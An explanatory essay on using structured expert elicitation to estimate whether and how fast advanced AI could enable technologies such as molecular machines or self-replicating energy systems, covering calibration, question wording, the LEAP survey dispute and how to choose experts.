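# Asking scientists what advanced AI could build, and how fast: structured expert elicitation

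## What is being asked, and why opinions need a procedure

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities or ranges and combining them. Regulators, climate scientists and health agencies use it when they have to decide something before anyone can make the measurements that would settle it. Claims that AI systems will soon design molecular machines, new organisms or a computer that breaks today's encryption put people in the same position. The chemists, biologists and physicists who understand the obstacles are the obvious people to ask, but they rarely attach probabilities to such claims.

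Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a typical claim from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra expects that a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents gets to work, it will probably have invented things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. The argument is first that AI systems will become far better researchers than people, and second that enough such researchers can build almost anything within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds the first step plausible but complains that almost nobody works on the second by estimating how hard particular technologies are. It proposes to define one technology exactly, fix some assumptions about the AI (how many workers, how fast they run, what equipment they control), and then estimate the time or resources they would need.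 The institute mainly has engineering calculations in mind, but where the data run out, the estimate rests on somebody's judgment.

### Possible, when, and at what price

A chemist who says molecular machines "won't happen" may mean that thermodynamics forbids them, that they will take a century, or that nobody will pay for them. These answers address separate questions about feasibility, timing and cost. A technology is feasible if it is physically possible and some engineering path leads to it with stated resources. When it arrives depends on feasibility, but also on who tries to build it, how hard they try, and luck. Its cost can remain uncertain long after the other two questions are settled.

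Rocketry shows how far apart the first two can be. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion and calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough to help a rocket escape the Earth's gravity, while gunpowder would not. This was a strong argument for feasibility, but it didn't predict when a rocket would reach space. The first one did so 41 years later, funded by a wartime weapons programme. Epoch AI, which uses this example, argues that showing a plausible path is in some ways easier than predicting when anyone will take it. It also concedes that it hand-picked its successes, and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. For cost, Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* lists a 2013 study in which experts estimated how expensive small light-water reactors would be. Nobody doubted that the reactors would work.

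Advanced AI would affect the three unequally. It cannot build a machine that physics forbids, though it might find a path that people had missed. It could bring a date much closer, and it could make design nearly free without changing the price of a factory. If an expert gives one number for "nanotechnology with AI", readers can't see these differences.

### The vocabulary, in numbers

Suppose an analyst asks a chemist whether, by the end of 2035, any laboratory will demonstrate a machine that assembles a given 1,000-atom structure atom by atom. The chemist answers 20%. This is a subjective probability, which is how strongly one person believes something given all the evidence they have. It is not arbitrary, because the chemist must give 80% to the opposite outcome and, as Morgan notes, the belief should converge on the observed frequency where plenty of data exist on identical repeated events.

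The chemist gives a 90% range of $300 million to $6 billion for the cost of the machine, which leaves a 5% chance that the true cost is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. A quantile is the value below which an unknown quantity falls with a stated probability, so the two ends of the range are the chemist's 5% and 95% quantiles.

Suppose the analyst collects fifty such ranges from the chemist, on questions whose answers later become known. If about 45 of the ranges contain the true answer, the chemist is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match what happened. If only 30 do, the chemist is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow. A colleague's ranges might also contain the true answer 45 times out of fifty, but typically run from $10 million to $100 billion. The colleague is just as well calibrated, but the ranges are far less useful because the top of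 each is typically ten thousand times the bottom, compared with twenty times for the chemist. The narrowness of the ranges is called informativeness.

A conditional forecast is a probability on the assumption that something else is true. The chemist might say 45% if laboratories can hire a million AI workers by 2030, each as good as a competent chemist, and 3% if they cannot. Someone who gives that assumption a 40% chance is then committed to an overall figure:

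0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.198

which is the 20% the chemist started with.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with AI than without it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a malware study in which experts worked from a baseline where attackers without a language model succeed 25% of the time. An expert who answers 40% for the same attackers with a model estimates an uplift of 15 percentage points. The gap between the chemist's 45% and 3% is uplift only in a looser sense, because a world with a million AI chemists would differ from ours in more ways than the help they gave one laboratory.

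### What goes wrong when one simply asks

Ordinary words are the simplest way for experts to give their answers, but a poor one, because people use the same word for very different probabilities. In an exercise that Morgan reports, members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on the terms that the agency proposed to use in its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude across members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Sherman Kent, whom Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* calls the father of intelligence analysis, had earlier complained of the same problem in a US intelligence estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia in 1951.

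Numbers are meant to remove that ambiguity, but they bring problems of their own. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on training courses two questions about the 2011 census: how probable was it that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how probable that they had more than 2 million? The order was random, with about 90 people in each group. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The figure had become an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. In a smaller exercise, O'Hagan asked for an upper limit on the time a taxi would take to reach Heathrow. People's first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether the question asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. They seem to have treated "95%" as another way to say "very likely", which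 leaves the original ambiguity in place.

Overconfidence is the most persistent fault. In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so as little as 65% of the time. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions and finds the same tendency throughout. It also appears in physics, where for over two decades the uncertainty that specialists published around the recommended speed of light did not include today's best value. Overconfidence may be less severe than some of this evidence suggests. O'Hagan points out that researchers may choose quiz questions because the answers are surprising, and an expert who fears blame for an error may give ranges that are too wide. The first concern does not apply to the speed of light, because physicists were not answering a question chosen to surprise them.

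Picking more eminent experts does not obviously help. In an argument summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman point out that studies routinely show highly regarded experts doing no better than novices at such judgments. They want policy makers to test experts' estimates as strictly as they would data.

### Survey, committee, elicitation

An opinion survey collects quick answers from as many members of a field as will reply, and shows the spread of opinion in that field. It suits the question "what do AI researchers believe?" Respondents need not have studied the particular technology or read anything beforehand, so the median answer may come from people who thought about the question for two minutes.

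A consensus committee hears evidence, discusses it at length, and writes a text that every member can sign. Discussion helps members correct each other's mistakes, but junior members defer to senior ones, and a forceful member can sway the group without knowing more than the rest. O'Hagan adds that seeking agreement tends to produce an overconfident result. Readers of the final text often cannot tell whether the members agreed or merely stopped arguing.

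In a structured elicitation, the organisers choose and train a small panel of experts and give them a precisely worded question and a shared body of evidence. Each expert responds with probabilities or ranges and the reasons for them. The organisers want the panel to include every major school of thought, even those with few members, because the aim is to see the range of responsible judgment. Morgan is explicit that the panel is not a sample of a population.

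*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) describes three roles in an elicitation study. Subject-matter experts give the judgments, a specialist in probability trains them and structures the sessions, and a generalist who knows what the results are for keeps the questions relevant. The paper also distinguishes elicitation from peer review, in which experts assess a position that someone else has already taken. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows lighter versions of elicitation when time is short. Even the lightest version requires defining the question, choosing suitable experts, reviewing the evidence, guarding against bias and recording the reasons.

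Structured elicitation does not create knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes it as an evaluation of existing knowledge and warns against using it in place of data that someone could collect. According to Kotra and colleagues, the commission's staff had earlier objected that the US Department of Energy's plan for studying a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, relied too heavily on expert judgment as a substitute for measurement.

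### From bombs to reactors to ice sheets

The first well-known procedure came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In the early 1950s, two of its researchers asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several anonymous rounds with feedback in between, they ranged from 167 to 360. The work stayed secret for a decade before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in an academic journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

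Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that answers in most such exercises converge from round to round. Convergence is easy to mistake for accuracy. Seven people who move from a hundredfold disagreement to a twofold one may have learned from each other, or they may just have moved their answers towards the middle. No one could check the bomb estimate against the true figure.

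The next push came from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed its first study of the probability and consequences of severe reactor accidents. Because there were almost no statistics on meltdowns, experts had to fill many gaps with their judgment. Critics faulted how the study handled those judgments, and *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* notes that the study also lacked a comprehensive analysis of its uncertainty. The commission tried again with *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known to specialists as NUREG-1150, which covers five American plants. Its panels addressed narrow physical questions, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, or the probability that exploding hydrogen would wreck the ice condenser at the Sequoyah plant.

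Accounts of the panel's size conflict. Lorenz and Fritz write of several hundred experts. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports about 40 experts and roughly 1,000 probability distributions for a large nuclear safety study, which its abstract does not name but which closely matches NUREG-1150. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how many people gave formal judgments, because it comes from a description of the elicitation itself. According to the same abstract, the first round relied mostly on in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers criticised it strongly. For the second round, the organisers brought in experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, trained them in probability, helped them break questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and wrote down the results. Reviewers received that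 round much better.

The procedure can also affect the answer. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated earthquake hazards at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and a power industry institute did the same for 56 of them. Both used expert judgment and essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. According to Kotra and colleagues, reviewers traced the difference mostly to how each team had combined its experts' answers. The reviewers could hardly have found this without documentation.

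The method spread from the 1990s. Morgan and colleagues asked climate scientists how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and later how likely the Atlantic's overturning circulation was to collapse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses in public health policy, civil aviation and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where elicitation was a key aid to decisions.

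### Nobody knows both halves

The reactor panels were made up of people who knew reactors. For a technology that AI might enable, the relevant knowledge is split between two groups that seldom meet. A chemist who knows why atoms will not stay where they are placed may judge AI by a model that is two years old, while an AI researcher who follows every new model may not know which laboratory step takes six months.

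Suppose an AI researcher accepts both of the chemist's conditional figures, 45% with the million AI workers and 3% without, but thinks the workers are 80% likely to exist. The researcher's overall probability is then 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.03, or about 37%, against the chemist's 20%. They differ only on how likely the AI workers are, though their overall numbers make it look as if they disagree about molecular machines. A study can reveal this by collecting the conditional figures from the chemist and the chance of the condition from the AI researcher, but not by collecting one overall number from each.

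Even then, the 45% is a strange number to ask a chemist for, because no chemist has seen a million AIs work on a problem. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it, and that this danger grows as the answer depends less on natural science and more on how people and institutions behave. A chemist is much better placed to judge whether a given bond survives at room temperature than how fast an industry of AI laboratories would grow. Epoch AI suggests making the question easier to imagine by assuming a very large number of AIs that only match top human experts. If those AIs could build the machine within a few years, smarter ones surely could too, but a "no" for the weaker AIs doesn't settle whether smarter ones could.

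Checking the answers is harder still. Lorenz and Fritz observe that a probability that depends on stated assumptions may never be tested, unlike a forecast that a machine will exist by 2035. Even if it is tested, a single outcome would fit a wide range of probabilities, since one success is compatible with both 45% and 90%. Analysts therefore have to judge the experts on related questions to which the analysts already know the answers. They also have to work quickly, because a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and the AI the panel first had in mind may be out of date by the time the results appear.

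## Specifying the technology, the assumed AI and the time it would take

Experts on a panel can disagree usefully only if they all understand the question the same way. The three steps that JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed for Epoch AI in July 2026 (the technology, the AI, then the time or resources) work for a panel's questions as well as for engineering calculations. Epoch AI notes that the views are Denain and Ho's own.

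### A test that a machine can fail

Denain and Ho's example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. A physicist could start calculating from that description, but a forecaster would still need to know what fraction counts as large. Ideally, people who otherwise disagree would agree on whether someone had passed the test. Codebreaking has an unusually clear test, because anyone can check a claimed factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, by multiplying the factors.

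Molecular machines need a more careful definition. Suppose the question is still whether a laboratory will demonstrate a machine that assembles a given 1,000-atom structure atom by atom. A physicist who slowly pushed single atoms across a surface with a scanning probe microscope might satisfy a loose reading. To rule that out, the analyst could require a three-dimensional structure, finished within a day, with nobody steering the individual placements. The analyst could also require a second laboratory to confirm that at least 990 of the atoms are in the right positions. A chemist who gives the loose version a 20% probability might give the strict one 5%, so the conditions have to suit the purpose of the study. For example, the time limit matters a great deal if the concern is cheap manufacturing, but hardly at all if the study only asks whether the chemistry works.

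When no measurement can settle whether a technology exists, a panel's vote can be used instead. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI specialists and forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

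The median expert answered 80% to the first part ("ever?") and 2050 to the second ("when, if ever?"). Someone who gave both answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, not 50%. The median expert's later date, 2065, has a conditional probability of 75%, which makes the overall chance 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Splitting the question keeps doubts about feasibility out of the date, but readers have to combine the two answers to get the overall chance by a given year.

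### Which AI, how many, and with what hands

The term "advanced AI" does not specify how able the AI is, how many copies run, how fast they work, or what equipment they control. Denain and Ho suggest, as one option, an AI that can replace any remote worker and needs the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This specifies the AI's ability and ties the number of copies to the number of chips available. In the LEAP questions, an AI has a capability only if using it costs no more than paying a suitable professional for the same time, and if it is about as reliable as that professional.

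The number of AIs and their speed affect how long a project takes in different ways. A million AIs at human speed and ten thousand at a hundred times human speed do the same total work in a year. The smaller group would finish a design far sooner if it took fifty steps, each dependent on the one before, but both groups would take the same time to check a million unrelated molecules.

Experts are most likely to fill in their own assumptions about what equipment the AI has. One chemist may picture an AI that works like a remote employee, who can calculate, order supplies and tell a technician what to do, while another pictures an AI with a thousand robot-run laboratories. Their answers will differ even if they agree on all the chemistry. The analyst could ask about both cases, but covering every combination of assumptions takes too many questions. Three levels each of ability, speed and laboratory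 access make 27 versions of one question, and few experts will think carefully about the twentieth. It's better to choose two or three versions that differ in whatever the panel seems to disagree about.

The last step is to fix either the time or the resources and ask for the other. Experts can answer "How many years would it take, with a million AI workers and $10 billion?" or "How much money would it take to pass the test by 2035?" If the question specifies neither, an expert who says "thirty years" may be assuming a small grant.

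### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering is the closest existing method to this kind of analysis. It means working out a detailed, plausible path to a future technology from known physics, without claiming that anyone will follow it. Denain and Ho's most striking example is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a probe design published in the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart. They worked through the physics and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Denain and Ho want to add AI to the analysis by asking how much sooner the technology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human ability, and how much sooner if those AIs worked a hundred times faster.

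Denain and Ho address the objection that others have already done this work. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but we can learn little about particular machines from a growth rate. Denain and Ho give the example of a hundredfold rise in world output. Nobody could tell from that figure whether people had spread to the stars or learned to upload their brains. Other writers reason from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply fast, but Denain and Ho consider it weak evidence about AI.

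A more serious worry is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to be informative. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, they point to Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before it happened. They think the record of futurists in general "really doesn't look so bad", but admit that their examples are hand-picked. Two successes would be encouraging if there had been ten serious attempts but not if there had been five hundred, and nobody knows how many there were.

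The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho answer with the lower bound described earlier, which starts from AIs that only match top human experts. They note that economists already reason this way when they argue that merely human-level AI could push growth above 30% a year. If the estimate comes out negative, they hope it will at least show which AI abilities the disagreement depends on. Their answer is a good reason to start an elicitation with human-level AI, which a chemist can imagine by thinking of colleagues.

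### A power grid that builds itself

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example with AI assumptions built in, an analysis of solar power by Damon Binder. Binder trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* asks how fast an energy system could reproduce if robots supplied all the labour. The central quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free, panels could not reproduce faster than that allows, so the payback time sets a ceiling on growth:

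growth rate ≤ 1 / payback time

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mostly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder instead designs for a one-year life, using a thin plastic film that is rolled out over the ground and stapled down, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick. A system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, counting every layer, cable, battery and transmission tower.

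Building the factories also takes energy. An aluminium smelting pot takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it produces in a year embodies about 62, so the pot must run for 16 days before the energy embodied in its metal matches the energy used to build it. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most pots are new, so the energy used to build them is large relative to the energy embodied in the metal they have produced. After counting the factories and the time needed to build them, Binder finds that the 1,000-kilometre system could double in 16 days at best. Across four designs, and with up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

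These figures limit only how fast energy production could grow. With present-day methods, making energy free would raise the whole economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be tighter constraints than energy, and finds them harder to analyse from first principles. The design also depends on parts that don't yet exist at scale. Its battery catalyst, for example, has to last a year, but laboratories have demonstrated only hundreds of hours.

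The AI assumption is also less specific than Denain and Ho would like. Binder assumes plentiful robot labour and "decades of engineering advances", but doesn't specify how many AIs there would be or how fast they would work. The analysis therefore estimates how fast the grid could double once it existed, but not when the first panel would be produced. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

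A panel could take over at that point. Ten processes account for roughly 90% of what the factories add to the estimate, and Binder used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to size the plants. An analyst could ask metallurgists and electrochemists for ranges on those ten processes, and ask catalyst specialists how likely a catalyst is to last a year. They could answer these questions much more easily than they could predict an industrial explosion.

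### Splitting the years

For a technology that nobody has built, the simplest way to bring AI into a time estimate is to split the project into thinking, experiments, construction and approval, and then to divide each part by the amount that AI would speed it up:

new time = thinking / a + experiments / b + construction / c + approval / d

Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, with four years of thinking, six years of experiments, and nothing to construct or approve. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, the project takes 4/100 + 6, or 6.04 years, which is only about 1.7 times faster overall. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly help further, because the six years of experiments would remain. If AI also halves the time the experiments take, the total falls to 0.04 + 3, or 3.04 years. If the technology also needs two years to build a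 plant and one year for a permit, and AI shortens neither, the total returns to 6.04 years.

The calculation also shows that the chemist's uncertainty matters more than the AI researcher's. Suppose the AI researcher cannot say whether AI will think 10 times or 1,000 times faster. The thinking then takes between a day and a half and five months, a difference of less than half a year in the finishing date. If the chemist cannot say whether the experiments would shrink to two years or stay at six, the date moves by four years. On these numbers, a study that spent most of its effort on forecasting AI would be working on the smaller uncertainty.

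A bench scientist can judge how long each experiment takes, how many could run side by side, and how much of the six years was spent waiting for an instrument or for someone free to do the work. An AI researcher can judge how fast the AI would think, how many copies would run and when they might exist. Plant engineers and regulators know more than either about construction and approval. The number of experiments that better thinking would make unnecessary is hard to assign to one group of experts, because it depends on both the chemistry and the AI. One way to estimate it would be to show chemists the full record of a finished project and ask which experiments a perfect adviser would have told them to skip.

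The formula applies only when the parts follow one another, but in practice people think while experiments run. If two of the four thinking years overlapped with the experiments, the project would have taken eight years without the hundredfold speed-up and about six with it, an overall gain of a factor of 1.3. The analyst should therefore ask about overlap before applying the formula.

### Can AI shorten the experiments?

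Ajeya Cotra's forecast of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two implies that advanced AI could greatly shorten the time needed to develop a technology. Part of the reasoning is that superhuman AI agents would also develop "even more powerful successors", so within months a better generation would be working on whatever had slowed the first. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026, AI Frontiers) argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. In the essay, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. If laboratories mostly wait for staff and equipment, such an economy could soon give them a thousand times as much of both, and experiments that now queue for years could run in parallel.

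*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and makes nanotechnology the last of three stages, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. It argues from experience curves and biological analogies that tiny robots could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. Denain and Ho call this kind of analogy weak when it stands alone, and the argument concerns how fast the robots would multiply after somebody had made the first one.

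The best evidence on the other side comes from Binder's own figures, though Binder doesn't use them that way. Refining copper or nickel by electrolysis takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in branching spikes. Titanium producers still use a long-established method that consumes a lot of energy, because none of the alternatives people have tried has worked out. The battery catalyst is an even better example, because directly testing whether it lasts a year takes a year, no matter how many robots are available. Chemists can age a sample faster with heat, but they then have to assume that heat does the same damage as time.

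Economists expect other delays, even if AI greatly speeds up research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave economists a scenario in which autonomous researchers collapse years of research into months or even days by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist still expects the US economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. For the overall forecast, economists cited slow adoption, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. Because the scenario already assumes faster research, their caution there is about construction, approval and use, and hardly at all about experiments.

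The two sides could both be right about different experiments. More laboratories help when experiments are short and don't depend on each other's results, but they help very little when ten durability tests must be run one after another. A chemist can say which case a project resembles, and that would settle more than further argument about how capable the AI will be.

### "Could AI build nanotechnology?"

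As it stands, this question has no answer. "Nanotechnology" already covers products on sale, so a literal-minded expert could say yes and leave. "Could" may ask about physics or about dates, and "AI" may mean this year's models or a superintelligence. With the 1,000-atom test in place of the word "nanotechnology", which was also the subject of a US committee on molecular manufacturing in 2006, the analyst could ask the following:

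| Question | Form of the answer | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does any known physical law prevent a machine from passing the test? | Probability | Physicists, chemists |
| Which steps has no laboratory yet demonstrated, and how long would each take a well-funded human team? | A list, with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for thinking, experiments, construction and approval | Chemists who place atoms for a living |
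| Will laboratories be able to hire a million AI workers by 2030, each as good as a competent chemist? | Probability | AI researchers |
| If so, and if laboratories stay as they are, will a machine pass the test by the end of 2035? | Conditional probability | Chemists, after a briefing on the AI |
| What if the AI workers also control 1,000 robot-run laboratories? | Conditional probability | Chemists and roboticists |
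| What would the first machine cost, and the hundredth? | Quantiles | Process engineers |

A big gap between the fourth and fifth answers would mean the chemists blame a shortage of laboratories for most of the delay. If the two answers are close and both low, the chemists probably see an obstacle that equipment cannot remove, and the list of undemonstrated steps should show where that obstacle is.

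### Three scenarios and a vote

Even careful authors get wording wrong, as an argument over LEAP's first survey shows. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, aimed to find out what experts and the public believe about AI's future and why. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can book a week-long family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.

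Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that this was far too much progress for the lowest option. Respondents could not choose stagnation, and the label "slow" might anchor them to a high starting point. Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

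Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress, and every extra scenario would have taken more of respondents' time and attention. Some panelists even thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard answered that a sophisticated panel can still be anchored, and cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they replied in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Murphy considered this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities.

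Bouchard is right that you can't tell from an answer how much the question's wording shaped it, and right to want a lower option. But the complaint about software is weaker now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert just over three hours, with an 80% success rate. Completing half of all eight-hour software jobs by 2030 no longer seems too ambitious for the lowest option.

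The other fault was easier to prove. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was, but the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows that the two quantities can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly.

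Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel would recognise it with 90% probability, and would wrongly declare it with 20% probability if it had not happened. The chance that the panel's most common answer is "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361

which is 36%, well above the 23% that the expert believes. Asking for a share of votes adds a further twist. Imagine that 90 panelists out of 100 would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20 would choose it otherwise. If the score penalises the square of the error, as LEAP's did, the best answer is 36. If it penalises the plain size of the error, the best answer is 20, the result in the likelier case. The expert's beliefs are the same throughout. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios, and titotal reports that at least one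 of them, an experienced forecaster, admitted to misreading the question.

The institute asked in this indirect way because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. The researchers can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute added that someone who stubbornly answers "rapid" whatever happens may still predict their colleagues' votes well. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which drew on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that as fair. The institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

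The correction makes the sentence true, but it doesn't show which question each respondent thought they were answering. titotal would ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a scorable question about the panel's vote. Karger and colleagues asked a different group the direct question in their study of the economy. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow, compared with the 28% the institute originally reported from LEAP's experts. The wording may explain some of that gap, but the respondents and dates also differed, and the new study kept the same slow scenario as its lowest option. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers would have to give each version to a randomly chosen half of one panel. Murphy says LEAP has begun testing framing.

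## Choosing whom to ask

An analyst who has written out the questions about the 1,000-atom machine already knows most of the specialties the panel needs. To find the rest, the analyst can list every step between today's best demonstration and the finished machine, then look for people who have tried each step and failed. One may know how firmly a placed atom stays in place, and another may know how soon a microscope tip wears out. If only one panelist understands a step, it's worth adding someone from a neighbouring field, because otherwise nobody would notice that panelist's mistakes.

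### Recruiting

Large surveys recruit from lists of candidates. The Forecasting Research Institute drew its panel from lists of highly cited AI researchers and economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, these lists were expanded to about 4,000 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. People with strong views may be more likely to reply, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the group they had originally planned to invite on age, experience, employment at a leading AI laboratory and other characteristics, but this barely changed the results.

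Weights cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, though. Chemists who think molecular machines are nonsense will tend to ignore an invitation to a study on the subject, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from colleagues who accept. On a panel of a dozen, two missing sceptics could change the result, so the analyst should approach sceptics personally.

### Reputation is a weak guide

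The simplest way to choose experts is to invite the most eminent people. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this approach on 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer test questions. They answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, saw and discussed each other's estimates, and answered again.

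Participants in each workshop agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in either round of any workshop.

More eminent people may still be somewhat more accurate. In the second round, higher-rated people tended to do better in five of the six workshops, though in one of those the correlation was barely positive. The average correlation across all six, weighted by size, is about 0.18, which would explain only 3% of the variation in accuracy. But with 13 to 25 people answering at most ten questions, the measure is noisy, and each workshop could easily miss a modest advantage. Discussion had a much clearer effect. Average accuracy improved in every workshop, and in all but one the group's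 final average was about as good as the top-rated person's answers, or better.

Other studies also find little in a CV that predicts good judgment. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Age, title and employer made no clear difference to how well they did, though the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the rest. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published findings would replicate. Education and publications did not predict their accuracy, but knowledge of statistics did so moderately. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their field, which an interviewer can listen for.

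Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to find the accurate ones. Only one of the 124 people at the workshops withheld their estimates, though organisers sometimes worry that distinguished scientists will refuse to be tested.

### Too close to the work

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast the results of six published mouse studies that independent laboratories were repeating. For each study, participants gave the probability that the repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and the probability that the effect would match the original in size. On average, the researchers gave 75% for the first and 50% for the second. Five of the repeats had reported results by the time of the paper, and none had found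 a statistically significant effect or matched the original effect size.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who says 75% about an event that doesn't happen scores 0.75², or about 0.56. The researchers averaged 0.55 on significance, 0.26 on effect size and 0.40 overall, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

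Experience helped a little. On the three studies that both groups forecast, the researchers scored 0.43 for significance and the trainees 0.51 (lower is better). Researchers did slightly worse on studies close to their own work (0.61) than on others (0.52), although that difference could be chance. Their scores also tended to be worse when they were more confident.

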